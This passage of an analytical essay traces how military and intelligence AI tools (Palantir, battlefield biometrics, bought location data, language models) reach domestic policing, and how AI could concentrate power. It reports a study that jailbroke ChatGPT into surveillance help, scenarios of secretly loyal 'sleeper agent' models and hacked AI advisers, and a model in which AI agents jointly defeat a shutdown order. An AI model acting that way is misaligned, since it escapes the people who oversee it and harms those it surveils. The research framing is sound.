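A better study would choose its capabilities before finding out what happened to them. Researchers could take every method in a set of old counterinsurgency manuals and colonial police handbooks, and record whether police at home adopted it within, say, twenty years and how much it cost to adapt. They would also need to compare these with similar methods that no army had used abroad, perhaps taken from police trade journals of the same period. If police adopted the methods used abroad more often than equally cheap and useful ones from the journals, that would be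 evidence that foreign use matters. Comparing countries that fought such wars with countries that did not would help separate the effect of foreign use from general trends in policing.

Political scientists could test the claim about power with the lists they already keep of coup attempts worldwide since 1950. They could record whether the troops in each attempt had fought abroad, then compare how often attempts with and without such troops succeeded. These lists leave out leaders who never had to attempt a coup because their opponents gave in first, as French ministers nearly did in 1958, so researchers would also have to count serious threats of force.

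## AI tools already shared between war, intelligence and policing

Historians can usually find out which army or police force first used a tear gas. Software is harder to trace, because an army and an immigration agency can buy the same product in the same year from a company that first designed it for banks. An AI tool used in both war and policing may have been used abroad first, used at home first, or bought by both kinds of agency on the open market. The route matters to anyone who wants to stop this sharing, because a ban on giving military equipment to police can block transfers from the military but not purchases that police make themselves.

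### Palantir's route from spies to deportation officers

Palantir, an American data-analysis company founded in 2003, was inspired by software that PayPal staff used to spot fraudulent payments. The CIA's investment fund was an early investor, and intelligence agencies became Palantir's first important customers. American units in Iraq and Afghanistan later used its software to map the networks behind roadside bombs. The Los Angeles police began using it in about 2009 and the New Orleans police in 2012. Most of New Orleans's city council learned that its police were using the software only when journalists reported it in 2018.

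The software's basic function is to link records. If a phone number appears in both a visa application and a police report, the program connects the two, and an analyst can follow the connection to an address, a car or a relative. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how intelligence agencies used tools such as Palantir's Gotham to merge many kinds of data into a picture of a person's daily routine and associates. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to find unknown connections between people listed in government and commercial databases.

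ICE now uses the company's work more directly, through a tool called ELITE. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the tool fills a map with people whom officers might deport and shows a dossier on each, with a "confidence score" for their current address. Officers use it to find places where many such people may live. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* puts the contracts behind ICE's wider system at $160 million, and argues that the scores are hard to reconcile with the law on warrants and probable cause. If a score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance that the address is right, officers who visit ten such homes should expect to find the wrong people in two of them.

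The AI in ELITE reads addresses from criminal records and warrants that are too untidy for ordinary software, according to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) public list of AI uses. DHS first presumed that the tool was "high-impact", a label that brings extra testing and monitoring, and then decided that it was not. That decision is defensible for reading addresses alone, but much less so given what officers do with the addresses.

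ICE also uses Palantir technology to sort tips from the public with large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to read and write. FedScoop reports that these models are commercially available and have not been trained on the agency's data. The model writes a short summary of each tip in a field labelled "BLUF", according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The label is military shorthand for "bottom line up front".

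The American military has put a language model into Palantir's Maven Smart System to search and summarise intelligence reports, according to investigations cited in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon also announced deals with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. Soldiers and deportation officers are therefore adopting language models at about the same time and from the same commercial market, and neither group had to wait for the other to develop them.

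Record-linking software fits the boomerang pattern better, since intelligence agencies paid for much of Palantir's growth before police bought its product. But police were already using a program called Analyst's Notebook to chart suspects' connections in the 1990s. Palantir's work for intelligence agencies and the military probably gave American police a more powerful version of a tool they already had and would have kept buying anyway.

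ICE is now connecting more of its own data. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reported in October that the agency had 12 AI applications in use and was joining its criminal investigators' records with its deportation officers' records using MuleSoft, an ordinary business product. Outsiders can't easily follow all of this. A critical report described in Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* counted 238 AI uses at DHS by 2025, more than half of them at ICE and the border agency, and said the department kept more than 60 uses on an unpublished internal list.

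### Face scans in Afghanistan and in American streets

In Afghanistan, American soldiers carried a handheld device that recorded a person's fingerprints, irises and face and compared them with a watchlist. The results went into a central military database, which had received 6.4 million submissions by late 2011, according to the Biometrics Identity Management Agency's *Annual Report FY11*. When more than 475 prisoners, many of them Taliban, tunnelled out of a Kandahar jail in April 2011, Afghan and allied forces caught 75 within days, often with the help of scans taken before the escape.

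The Pentagon agency that ran the database saw it as more than a tool for wars abroad. Its director wrote in a report that the military "cannot put it on a shelf" until the next war. The report also promised to strip adversaries of their anonymity on battlefields, at border crossings and "within the United States".

In January 2007 the Pentagon decided to share unclassified biometric records of foreigners with other American agencies that worked on counterterrorism, according to GAO's *Defense Biometrics* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors. By 2011 the military database had a direct link to the FBI's but not yet to the one at DHS. The Army's main handheld device did not follow the common format, so about 630,000 records, or 13 per cent of the military's total, could not be searched automatically against the FBI's files. The agencies later improved data sharing with DHS, and an official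 told Defense Daily that military identity data had become "vital" for vetting people at the border and applicants for immigration benefits.

A visa officer has good reason to want to know that an applicant's fingerprints were on a bomb in Kandahar. But records collected from Afghans and Iraqis identify very few people in Ohio, so officers scanning faces in American cities needed images of Americans' faces to compare them with.

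Domestic agencies already had a central biometric database and face-matching software, so neither had to come from the battlefield. The Department of Homeland Security's biometric database dates from 1994, ten years before the military's. Police in Tampa, Florida, used face recognition to scan the Super Bowl crowd in January 2001, before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq began.

Portable face recognition has a closer connection to the wars. In 2013, police in San Diego County were photographing people with tablets and phones and getting back a name and criminal history within moments. Winston (2013) found that 25 agencies, including ICE and the Border Patrol, shared 133 of these devices and had run 5,629 searches in ten months, without a public hearing beforehand. The supplier, FaceFirst, was a spinoff of a military contractor. However, the faces in the database came from about 348,000 local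 arrestees, and Justice Department and DHS grants paid for the program. Two years later, Williams's *Facial Recognition Software A New Tool For Local Police* described dozens of departments adopting software of a kind that soldiers and spies had used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Military use came first, so it is plausible that police borrowed the idea, though they might have thought of it anyway.

Today's best-known system has an even weaker link to the battlefield. In spring 2025 DHS launched Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to scan the faces of people they stop. It runs on software from NEC, a Japanese electronics company, and compares faces with passport, visa and criminal justice photographs, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported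 that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. War-zone records can only be a tiny share of those images, although the military's figure of 6.4 million submissions is older and measures something different.

In this case, the technology came mostly from the commercial market and the photographs mostly from civilian records. The practice of an officer stopping a stranger, scanning them and identifying them through a remote database may have come from the wars. Function creep is more certain here, because people gave the government their photographs to get a passport, and agents now use such photographs to identify people in the street.

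Agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected illegal immigrants, Bloomberg News found. People cannot opt out, and ICE keeps the scans for 15 years, even those of citizens, according to EPIC (2025). Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* cites an estimate that ICE had used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026. It also reports that the app's makers did not design it to identify people reliably in the street, and that DHS approved it only after dropping its own privacy rules. The app misidentified one woman twice in a single raid, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, although ICE has called its results "definitive".

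The next users are local police. In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed a DHS document on a similar app for officers who work on ICE's behalf, potentially in more than a thousand agencies. The app checks a face against more than 250 million government records, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Michigan Public, 2026). ICE also plans to spend over $100 million on a network of analysts who will answer identity queries from its field offices, according to *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (Kimery, 2026).

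### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

American agencies can buy personal records that they would need a judge's permission to demand. Critics call this the commercial data loophole. Suppose that a nurse in Denver puts a weather app on her phone:

1. The app records where the phone is every few minutes, and its maker sells the records to a data broker.
2. The broker sells them on without her name, but each record carries the same advertising number, so her movements stay together.
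3. An agency buys the records of every phone in Denver.
4. An analyst sees that one phone spends its nights at a certain house and its working days at a certain hospital. Only one person fits.
5. A language model connects the phone to things she has posted online under another name, and writes a page on where she worships, whom she meets and which protests she might join.

In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement from *Carpenter*, the precedent for the Baltimore camera-plane ruling, to location records covering even a short time, because a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. But agencies maintain that these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to produce records, and that they therefore need no warrant to buy records from a broker, who sells them willingly.

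The agencies' case has some merit, since a private detective, an advertiser or a foreign spy can buy the same records, and it may seem strange to forbid them only to the government. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest the nurse. She also never chose to give the police a record of her movements, any more than Timothy Carpenter did by carrying a phone.

The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has not disclosed how much. According to press reports collected by Just Security, Special Operations Command bought location data in 2020 from sources that included a Muslim prayer app with 98 million downloads, and the Defense Intelligence Agency received phone locations from inside the United States. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database that adds 100 billion records of internet traffic a day. The Pentagon's technology chief says law and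 policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans, but his assurance doesn't cover these purchases because the Pentagon doesn't count them as mass surveillance.

Domestic surveillance was a main issue in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The government wanted to use the company's models on bulk commercial data about Americans, such as locations and web browsing, according to a New York Times story quoted in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI, as Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported.

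Civilian agencies buy location data too. In 2023 the inspector general of DHS found that ICE, Customs and Border Protection and the Secret Service had all broken privacy rules when they did so. This loophole differs from the usual boomerang because companies collected the data for advertising, then sold it to both the military and immigration agencies. But once the military has worldwide phone locations for its missions overseas, it can look up phones in Denver as easily as phones in Damascus.

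In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026. For now the intelligence agencies follow a 2024 framework that is meant to give "sensitive" data more protection, but it lets each agency decide what is sensitive and does not classify location records as sensitive. President Biden's rules on AI in national security went further, though they relied on agencies to police themselves. President Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026. The memorandum that replaced them, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, requires AI to be used consistently with civil liberties but leaves the details to a framework due in September.

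### What a language model adds

Older software could link two records only if they shared something exact, such as a name or phone number. A language model can link them by what a person writes about and how they write. In studies that Just Security cites, models matched anonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews that researchers had anonymised. An analyst can also start with a trait, for example by asking a model which people in a million messages seem likely to organise a protest.

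In Coyne and Hall's terms, buying the data reduces the legal cost of surveillance, and the model reduces the running cost. In a hypothetical example, an analyst takes two hours to profile one phone's owner, so profiling 100,000 people would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 years of one person's working time. If a model could write each profile for 20 cents, the whole set would cost $20,000. Savings of this order would let a single office run a programme that no agency could staff with analysts.

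AI profiles can still be wrong. Just Security quotes OpenAI's warning about a 2023 model, and current models make far fewer mistakes. But even a very accurate model does badly when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of one million are planning violence, and a model catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 950 planners and 9,990 innocent people, so more than nine in ten people on the list are innocent. An officer who has seen the model perform well on other tasks may not expect so many errors.

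Models also weaken rules that depend on what an analyst types, such as the limits on searching Section 702 data for Americans. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that an analyst could ask a model who is organising a protest and get an American's messages without entering anything that identifies that person. No public evidence shows that an agency has done this, but the FBI's uncounted filter searches came from a similar gap between what the rule called a search and what the software could do.

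### Testing a chatbot as a surveillance assistant

A government with little technical skill might once have needed to hire engineers or buy a finished system. Hussain tested how much help it could now get from an ordinary chatbot by sending ChatGPT 110 requests through its public website between March and May 2026. Each request used a new session with no account. The requests fell into seven categories, based on earlier research on AI risks and on surveillance systems that governments use. The percentages are the share of requests that produced substantive help.

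| Category | Typical requests | Number | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Camera networks, biometric checkpoints | 15 | 80% |
| Individual targeting | Profiling, locating or unmasking a person | 17 | 71% |
| Code | Programs to match faces or monitor messages | 17 | 65% |
| Disinformation and censorship | Fabricated news, networks of fake accounts | 18 | 44% |
| Privacy inference | Guessing health, politics or immigration status | 16 | 69% |
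| Autonomous planning | Systems that watch, score and alert by themselves | 15 | 53% |
| Combined systems | Several of these at once, such as social credit | 12 | 92% |

Half of the requests were plain, and 33 of those 55 (60 per cent) got substantive help at once. Hussain retried the other 22 with a standard phrase meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards, and 8 more succeeded. The remaining 55 requests were "jailbreaks" from the start, disguised as, for example, fiction or an official safety test, and 40 of them (73 per cent) worked. The two sets asked for different things, so the difference between these rates does not measure how much a disguise helps.

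Some answers mixed refusal with help. Asked about suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined in one sentence to give instructions, then described how a government would combine cameras, phone records and social media to identify the organisers. The high score for combined systems is perhaps the most worrying result, because these requests came closest to describing a police state.

The overall figure of 66 per cent is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles surveillance requests in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error, disguising them in ways that had already worked in a pilot, and a single person graded the answers. Two other AI models also graded the answers, and their grades matched that person's between 85 and 96 per cent of the time. Some requests, such as one for cameras that detect tired drivers, have obvious lawful uses. Hussain also did not compare the answers with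 what a web search would find. Hussain expects the help to matter little to skilled surveillance engineers and more to states that have few of them.

In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. An American consumer product was thus helping a foreign state watch its critics abroad. "Boomerang" describes such cases poorly, because the capability had no military or colonial stage.

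### Xinjiang and Israel

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a policing system for Xinjiang, the western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), it combines medical, biometric and location data, records of electricity use and phone messages, and databases of second-hand cars. Officials can also enter religious behaviour, such as a donation to a mosque. The cameras that feed it use advanced image recognition, including software meant to pick out Uyghur faces. But the choice of whom to detain seems to rest on simple fixed rules, such as "flag anyone who does this". Sania and colleagues conclude that repression on this scale does not require highly capable AI.

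The Xinjiang police developed the platform for use inside China, so its origin is domestic, even though Human Rights Watch traced its supply to a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. Someone who regards Xinjiang as a colony could reply that the system has been "abroad" from the start, as British methods were in Northern Ireland. On that view, one would look for its later spread to cities such as Shanghai. Similar tools elsewhere in China would be weak evidence of that spread, because the country also has a national programme, Sharp Eyes, that connects cameras and number-plate readers.

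Israel is a more natural place to look for military tools coming into use at home, since its army has ruled Palestinians in the occupied territories since 1967. An army intelligence unit developed Lavender, Israel's best-known military AI system, and used it to recommend people in Gaza as targets. The signs it relied on included frequent changes of phone and address, which are common in wartime. It reportedly had an error rate of about 10 per cent. The army says analysts checked each target against international law, but investigative reports describe checks of about 20 seconds, mainly to see whether the person was male.

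There is no public evidence that Israel has used Lavender on its own citizens, and it may no longer use the system even in Gaza. Using it to choose whom to kill inside Israel would do the government enormous political damage. Lavender's method of scoring everyone in a population by how closely they resemble known suspects would be much easier to use there, but officials would need similar data on Israelis.

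Since 2002 the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had collected call and location records from the country's phone companies for use against terrorism. In March 2020 the government ordered the agency to use these records to find Israelis who had been near someone with Covid-19. This was not an AI system in any strong sense, and the purpose was to save lives, but within days the government had turned a capability meant for enemies on the whole population. The Supreme Court ruled that April that the tracking needed legislation, which parliament then passed. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking mainly to infected people who would not cooperate with contact tracers. When the Omicron variant arrived that November, ministers brought back the wider tracking under emergency rules, then dropped it within a week.

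## How AI could turn returned capabilities into concentrated power

Officials can redirect a general-purpose AI model even faster than Israel's government redirected the Shin Bet's phone records, because they only have to describe the new task. Suppose an intelligence agency gives a model a foreign militia's messages and asks who is planning an attack. An official could give the same model a trade union's messages and ask who is planning a strike. Adapting the capability takes very little effort because nobody has to build a machine or train an analyst. The official would still need the union's messages, and the model might refuse, since developers train their models to decline some requests.

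AI models are also easy to copy. August Vollmer needed a classroom and many years to pass on his police methods, but a new copy of a model can do everything the original can. An agency can run thousands of copies for an afternoon and then switch them off, so one system can do the work of many analysts, and perhaps one day of many officers and soldiers.

### The price of reading a million people's messages

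Sania and colleagues write that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. To estimate roughly how much, suppose a government already has the text of every message that a million people send, and wants to read it all on the day it arrives. Assume each person sends 50 messages a day, each 15 words long, an analyst reads 250 words a minute, and an hour of the analyst's time costs $50.

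Reading one person's 750 words takes three minutes, so reading a million people's messages takes 50,000 hours. That is a full working day for 6,250 analysts, at a cost of $2.5 million. The agency would need about 10,000 analysts to cover weekends and holidays. Even East Germany's secret police had fewer than 6,000 full-time employees per million people in 1989.

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A million people's messages come to about a billion tokens a day, or about 750 words per person. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Using it to read all the messages would cost $8,000 a day, and having it write a 50-token note on each person would add $2,000. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 and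 $5 on Anthropic's price list, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists half-price rates for work submitted in batches.

| Reader | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | $2,500,000 | $910 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10,000 | $3.7 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 at half price | $625 | $230,000 |

Anthropic does not allow mass surveillance of Americans with its models, so the table shows only what models of this quality cost. If people wrote five times as much, every reading cost would rise about fivefold and the gap between analysts and models would remain. If the other terms of the cost inequality are zero, a programme that officials value at between about $4 million and $900 million a year would be worth running with the stronger model but not with analysts. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer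 scientist David Bader likewise says that profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical".

The calculation leaves out human review and the difficulty of obtaining the messages. If the model flagged 1 per cent of people each day, analysts would need 500 hours to reread their messages. This would cost $25,000, more than running the stronger model, and most of the people they checked would probably be innocent. Obtaining the messages may be even harder, because many apps encrypt them and legal limits on collection have lasted better than other limits.

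A small staff also makes a secret easier to keep. Suppose each employee independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exposing an illegal programme. The chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given year is about 63 per cent with 10,000 employees and about 1 per cent with 100. If a scandal would be equally damaging to officials in both cases, the expected damage is more than 60 times greater with the larger staff. Outsiders, such as employees of the phone company that supplies the messages, could still expose the smaller programme.

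Reading everyone's messages can also affect people the model never flags. Hussain cites earlier researchers who warned that people begin to censor themselves when they think the government is watching.

### How a few people could stage a coup with AI

A ruler who can identify every opponent still needs people to arrest them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need too. (Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.) Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, as the French conscripts did in 1961. If machines did these jobs, someone planning a coup would have far fewer people to persuade.

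The argument is about AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 the three researchers considered such AI far beyond existing systems but plausible enough to prepare for. Models have improved a lot since then, though no country has yet replaced its army with robots.

They describe three ways such AI could make a coup easier. One is that machines might be loyal to a single leader, which could happen even if nobody plots a coup. In one of their scenarios, a country under threat from a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Human officers can face the same conflict and will not all resolve it the same way, but copies of one model probably will.

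Machines might also have hidden loyalties. An executive at an AI company could order the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the army might buy one. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. According to Forethought, it would have been very difficult to do this to a prominent model unnoticed in 2025, because it took a lot of technical work. Once AI does that work, fewer people will have a chance to notice.

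Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead. Officials or executives with such a lead could use their AI to hack the army's machines or find loopholes in a constitution. In another scenario, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on, so that it tells them all at once that a coup already has broad support.

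This last trick would exploit how officers choose sides. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, cite research on coup attempts in Ghana, where officers acted on their expectations about which side would win. The plotters also wouldn't have to control the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

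### From an approved defence system to a self-coup

Even if AI gives someone more power, others may still be able to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, argues that any account of how concentrated power could lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. In the following path, every step has to succeed for an elected president to use a defence system to stay in office unlawfully.

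1. The armed forces buy an AI model for use against foreign enemies, under rules that exclude domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
2. The president gets those rules dropped, or finds a supplier that does not insist on them.
3. Security agencies turn the system on domestic data and use it to find and weaken the president's opponents.
4. The army replaces so many soldiers with machines that a small group can use force without the rest.
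5. The machines obey the president even when an order is illegal.
6. The president orders them to close the legislature or stop an election, and no other armed force prevents it.
7. Courts, officials, regional governments and the public fail to reverse the result.

If each step had a 50 per cent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the whole path would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance at each step, it would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real chances, and they could rise together, since a president who has already silenced critics will find it easier to get illegal orders carried out. Other paths exist, including coups by generals or company executives, so this path is only part of the total risk.

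The armed forces have already bought such a model. According to the Hoover Institution, the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million and ruled out domestic mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. The history of FISA's purpose test and of MINARET gives good reason to think a government could loosen such rules and use the system on its own citizens. But neither case led to a seizure of power, so they provide little evidence about the later steps.

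No government has ever run an army without soldiers. The closest precedents are cases where governments chose troops with few ties to the people they were sent to suppress, as Spanish ministers did in Asturias in 1934. These cases suggest that a government with a choice will use the force least likely to refuse. Whether machines would obey an illegal order depends on how engineers design and train them, and history offers almost no evidence on that. A well-designed machine might even be harder to corrupt than soldiers like Caesar's, who followed him partly because they wanted land.

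Two self-coups show how much a president may depend on soldiers. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress with the army's support, and stayed in power until 2000. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff and citizens obstructed them, many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. If machines that would obey any order had guarded the doors, the lawmakers might never have reached the chamber. The South Korean case is some of the best evidence for Forethought's claim that human reluctance is an important check, though Fujimori's success shows that it is not a reliable one.

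Control of communications can help a leader take power and keep it. Sahoo and Shenk contrast Turkey in 2016, where the government could still reach the public and dispute the coup plotters' claim to be winning, with Myanmar in 2021, where the army seized power through its ordinary chain of command and then used its control of communications to tighten its hold. AI could make censorship and propaganda cheaper in such a country, but Myanmar's generals seized power without using AI.

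### Losing control without a coup

Citizens could also lose much of their power without a coup and while elections continue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do, because they can refuse particular orders and because a government that treats them, or the people they come from, too badly risks being overthrown. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

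This resembles, in reverse, the link Otto Hintze drew between universal military service and constitutional liberty. It also means a defence system could weaken democracy without ever being used at home. Even if an army automated only to keep up with a foreign rival, the government would depend less on its people.

As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their people. These governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so the outcome probably depends a good deal on the institutions a country already has when it starts receiving the money. The comparison is also incomplete, because even an oil-rich ruler needs human police. And in the paper's worst case, leaders lose control to AI systems along with everyone else, which would be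 a disaster but would not concentrate power in a few people's hands.

Governments could lose control of particular systems much sooner. Sahoo and Shenk's November 2026 paper describes how officials might lose the ability to switch off an AI system even though every part of it follows its rules. In their model, the government has ordered a high-risk autonomous system to stop, and five AI agents run the computers it uses. One agent schedules work and can label a job as critical and create a standby copy of it. Another keeps services running by restarting critical jobs that have a standby copy. The stop order covers only the copies that existed when officials issued it, so the two agents can together restart the stopped system while the official record still shows that it is off.

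Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents. Sahoo and Shenk found that 10 of these groups could defeat the stop order, but no agent could do so alone from the normal starting state. An inspector who checked the agents one at a time from that state would therefore miss the problem. Checking emergency powers one at a time would fail in the same way. The model has four, each approved by a different office and harmless alone, but 7 of the 16 possible combinations let the stopped system run again. Issuing the stop order again may not help for long because the agents can restart the system, so officials have to block the restart itself.

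The two researchers worked this out by hand for a system they invented and did not test real agents, so 10 out of 31 is not a probability. They also do not claim that losing control of computers amounts to a coup. "Political power is not stored in a data centre," they write. People in institutions would first have to go along with the change, and someone would need armed force and some claim to legitimacy. They think it more plausible that a government already in office would use AI to strengthen its hold on power. An off-switch that nobody can override also carries a risk, because such a government could use it to shut down systems that its opponents or the courts rely on.

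### Why AI might not concentrate power

Other people would have AI too. A newspaper could use it to search thousands of leaked documents for illegal orders, and an opposition party could use it to plan its response. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had equally capable AI, so much of its argument depends on one group having a large lead. But spreading the most capable systems widely is also dangerous, because some people may use them to attack others.

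Courts may benefit less from AI than newspapers or political parties. A judge could use AI to review evidence faster, but the other side still needs time to answer and the judge still needs someone to enforce the ruling. The Ninth Circuit took sixteen months to rule on the troop deployment to Los Angeles. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while human thought and institutional timetables stayed much the same. If they are right, courts would have to deal with new ways of seizing power while working at roughly their present speed.

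Physical limits are a stronger objection to the idea that AI could enable a coup in the near future. A model can identify a protest's organisers, but holding a parliament building takes people or robots, and robots need fuel, spare parts and repairs. The generals who seized Algiers in 1961 failed partly because they lacked drivers and mechanics. Forethought replies that robots could do this work too. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and could cost less than $1 once factories made them in large numbers. But robots would also have to become much more capable than they were in 2025. Until they do, AI threatens democracy more through surveillance and propaganda than through robot armies.

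Giving up military AI could also endanger democracy. A country that cannot defend itself may lose its freedom to an invader, and Douglas Gibler's research suggests that threats to a country's territory help its leaders remove checks on their own power. A strong defence could therefore protect courts and elections. This argument is stronger for systems that are hard to use at home. Software that tracks submarines or guides missile defences is, like Madison's fleet, of little use against a legislature, but a swarm of small armed drones could be turned against one at least as easily as an army could. However, the same general-purpose model might run both kinds of system.

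The boomerang comparison may mislead, because companies developed frontier AI largely for civilian customers and the armed forces adopted it afterwards. WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, reported that the American military had used Anthropic's AI in what it called the most consequential operation in the Middle East since the Iraq war. A police force that wants a similar model can buy one from a company without the army's help. Commercial customers have already helped pay for its development, so military use abroad saves the police little, much as with Vollmer's pin maps.

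Foreign use is likely to matter more for things that companies do not sell to the public, such as model-controlled weapons, connections to classified data and model versions with fewer safeguards. These are expensive to develop, and a government that has them for use abroad could be tempted to use them at home.

AI suppliers can also keep more control over their products than suppliers of earlier tools could. An AI company can often update, restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, whereas a manufacturer cannot alter a rifle after selling it. This control lets the company act as a check on the government, but it also gives the company's executives power of their own, which is one reason Forethought worries about them as well as about presidents and generals.

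## Holding a capability to its purpose by contract

An AI company can prohibit certain government uses of its model by writing limits into the contract. Governments prefer an any-lawful-use clause, which lets them use the model for whatever the law allows. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over which kind of term should govern military AI. Their dispute is the best test so far of whether a supplier can restrict a frontier AI system to its approved purpose.

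### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a national security version called Claude Gov. The fullest public account of the terms is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But its usage policy always banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning attacks in which the model picks a target and fires without a human decision.

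The Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year contract with the company in July 2025.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

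Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat contradicted the first, because it treated Claude as essential rather than too dangerous to use.

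Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the assessment that it was a risk, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

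### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, quote Michael as saying that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company". He also told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The judge, Rita Lin, saw this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had asked to approve operations. Still, a commander facing incoming drones would not want to wait for an executive to answer a call.

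This argument has force, because a company that blocks surveillance today could use the same leverage for something worse later. But refusing to sell a product for two uses gives a company far less power than an army has, at least while the government can buy elsewhere. And under an any-lawful-use clause, the government's own lawyers, rather than voters, usually decide what is lawful in a secret programme, as they did for years with President Bush's warrantless interception.

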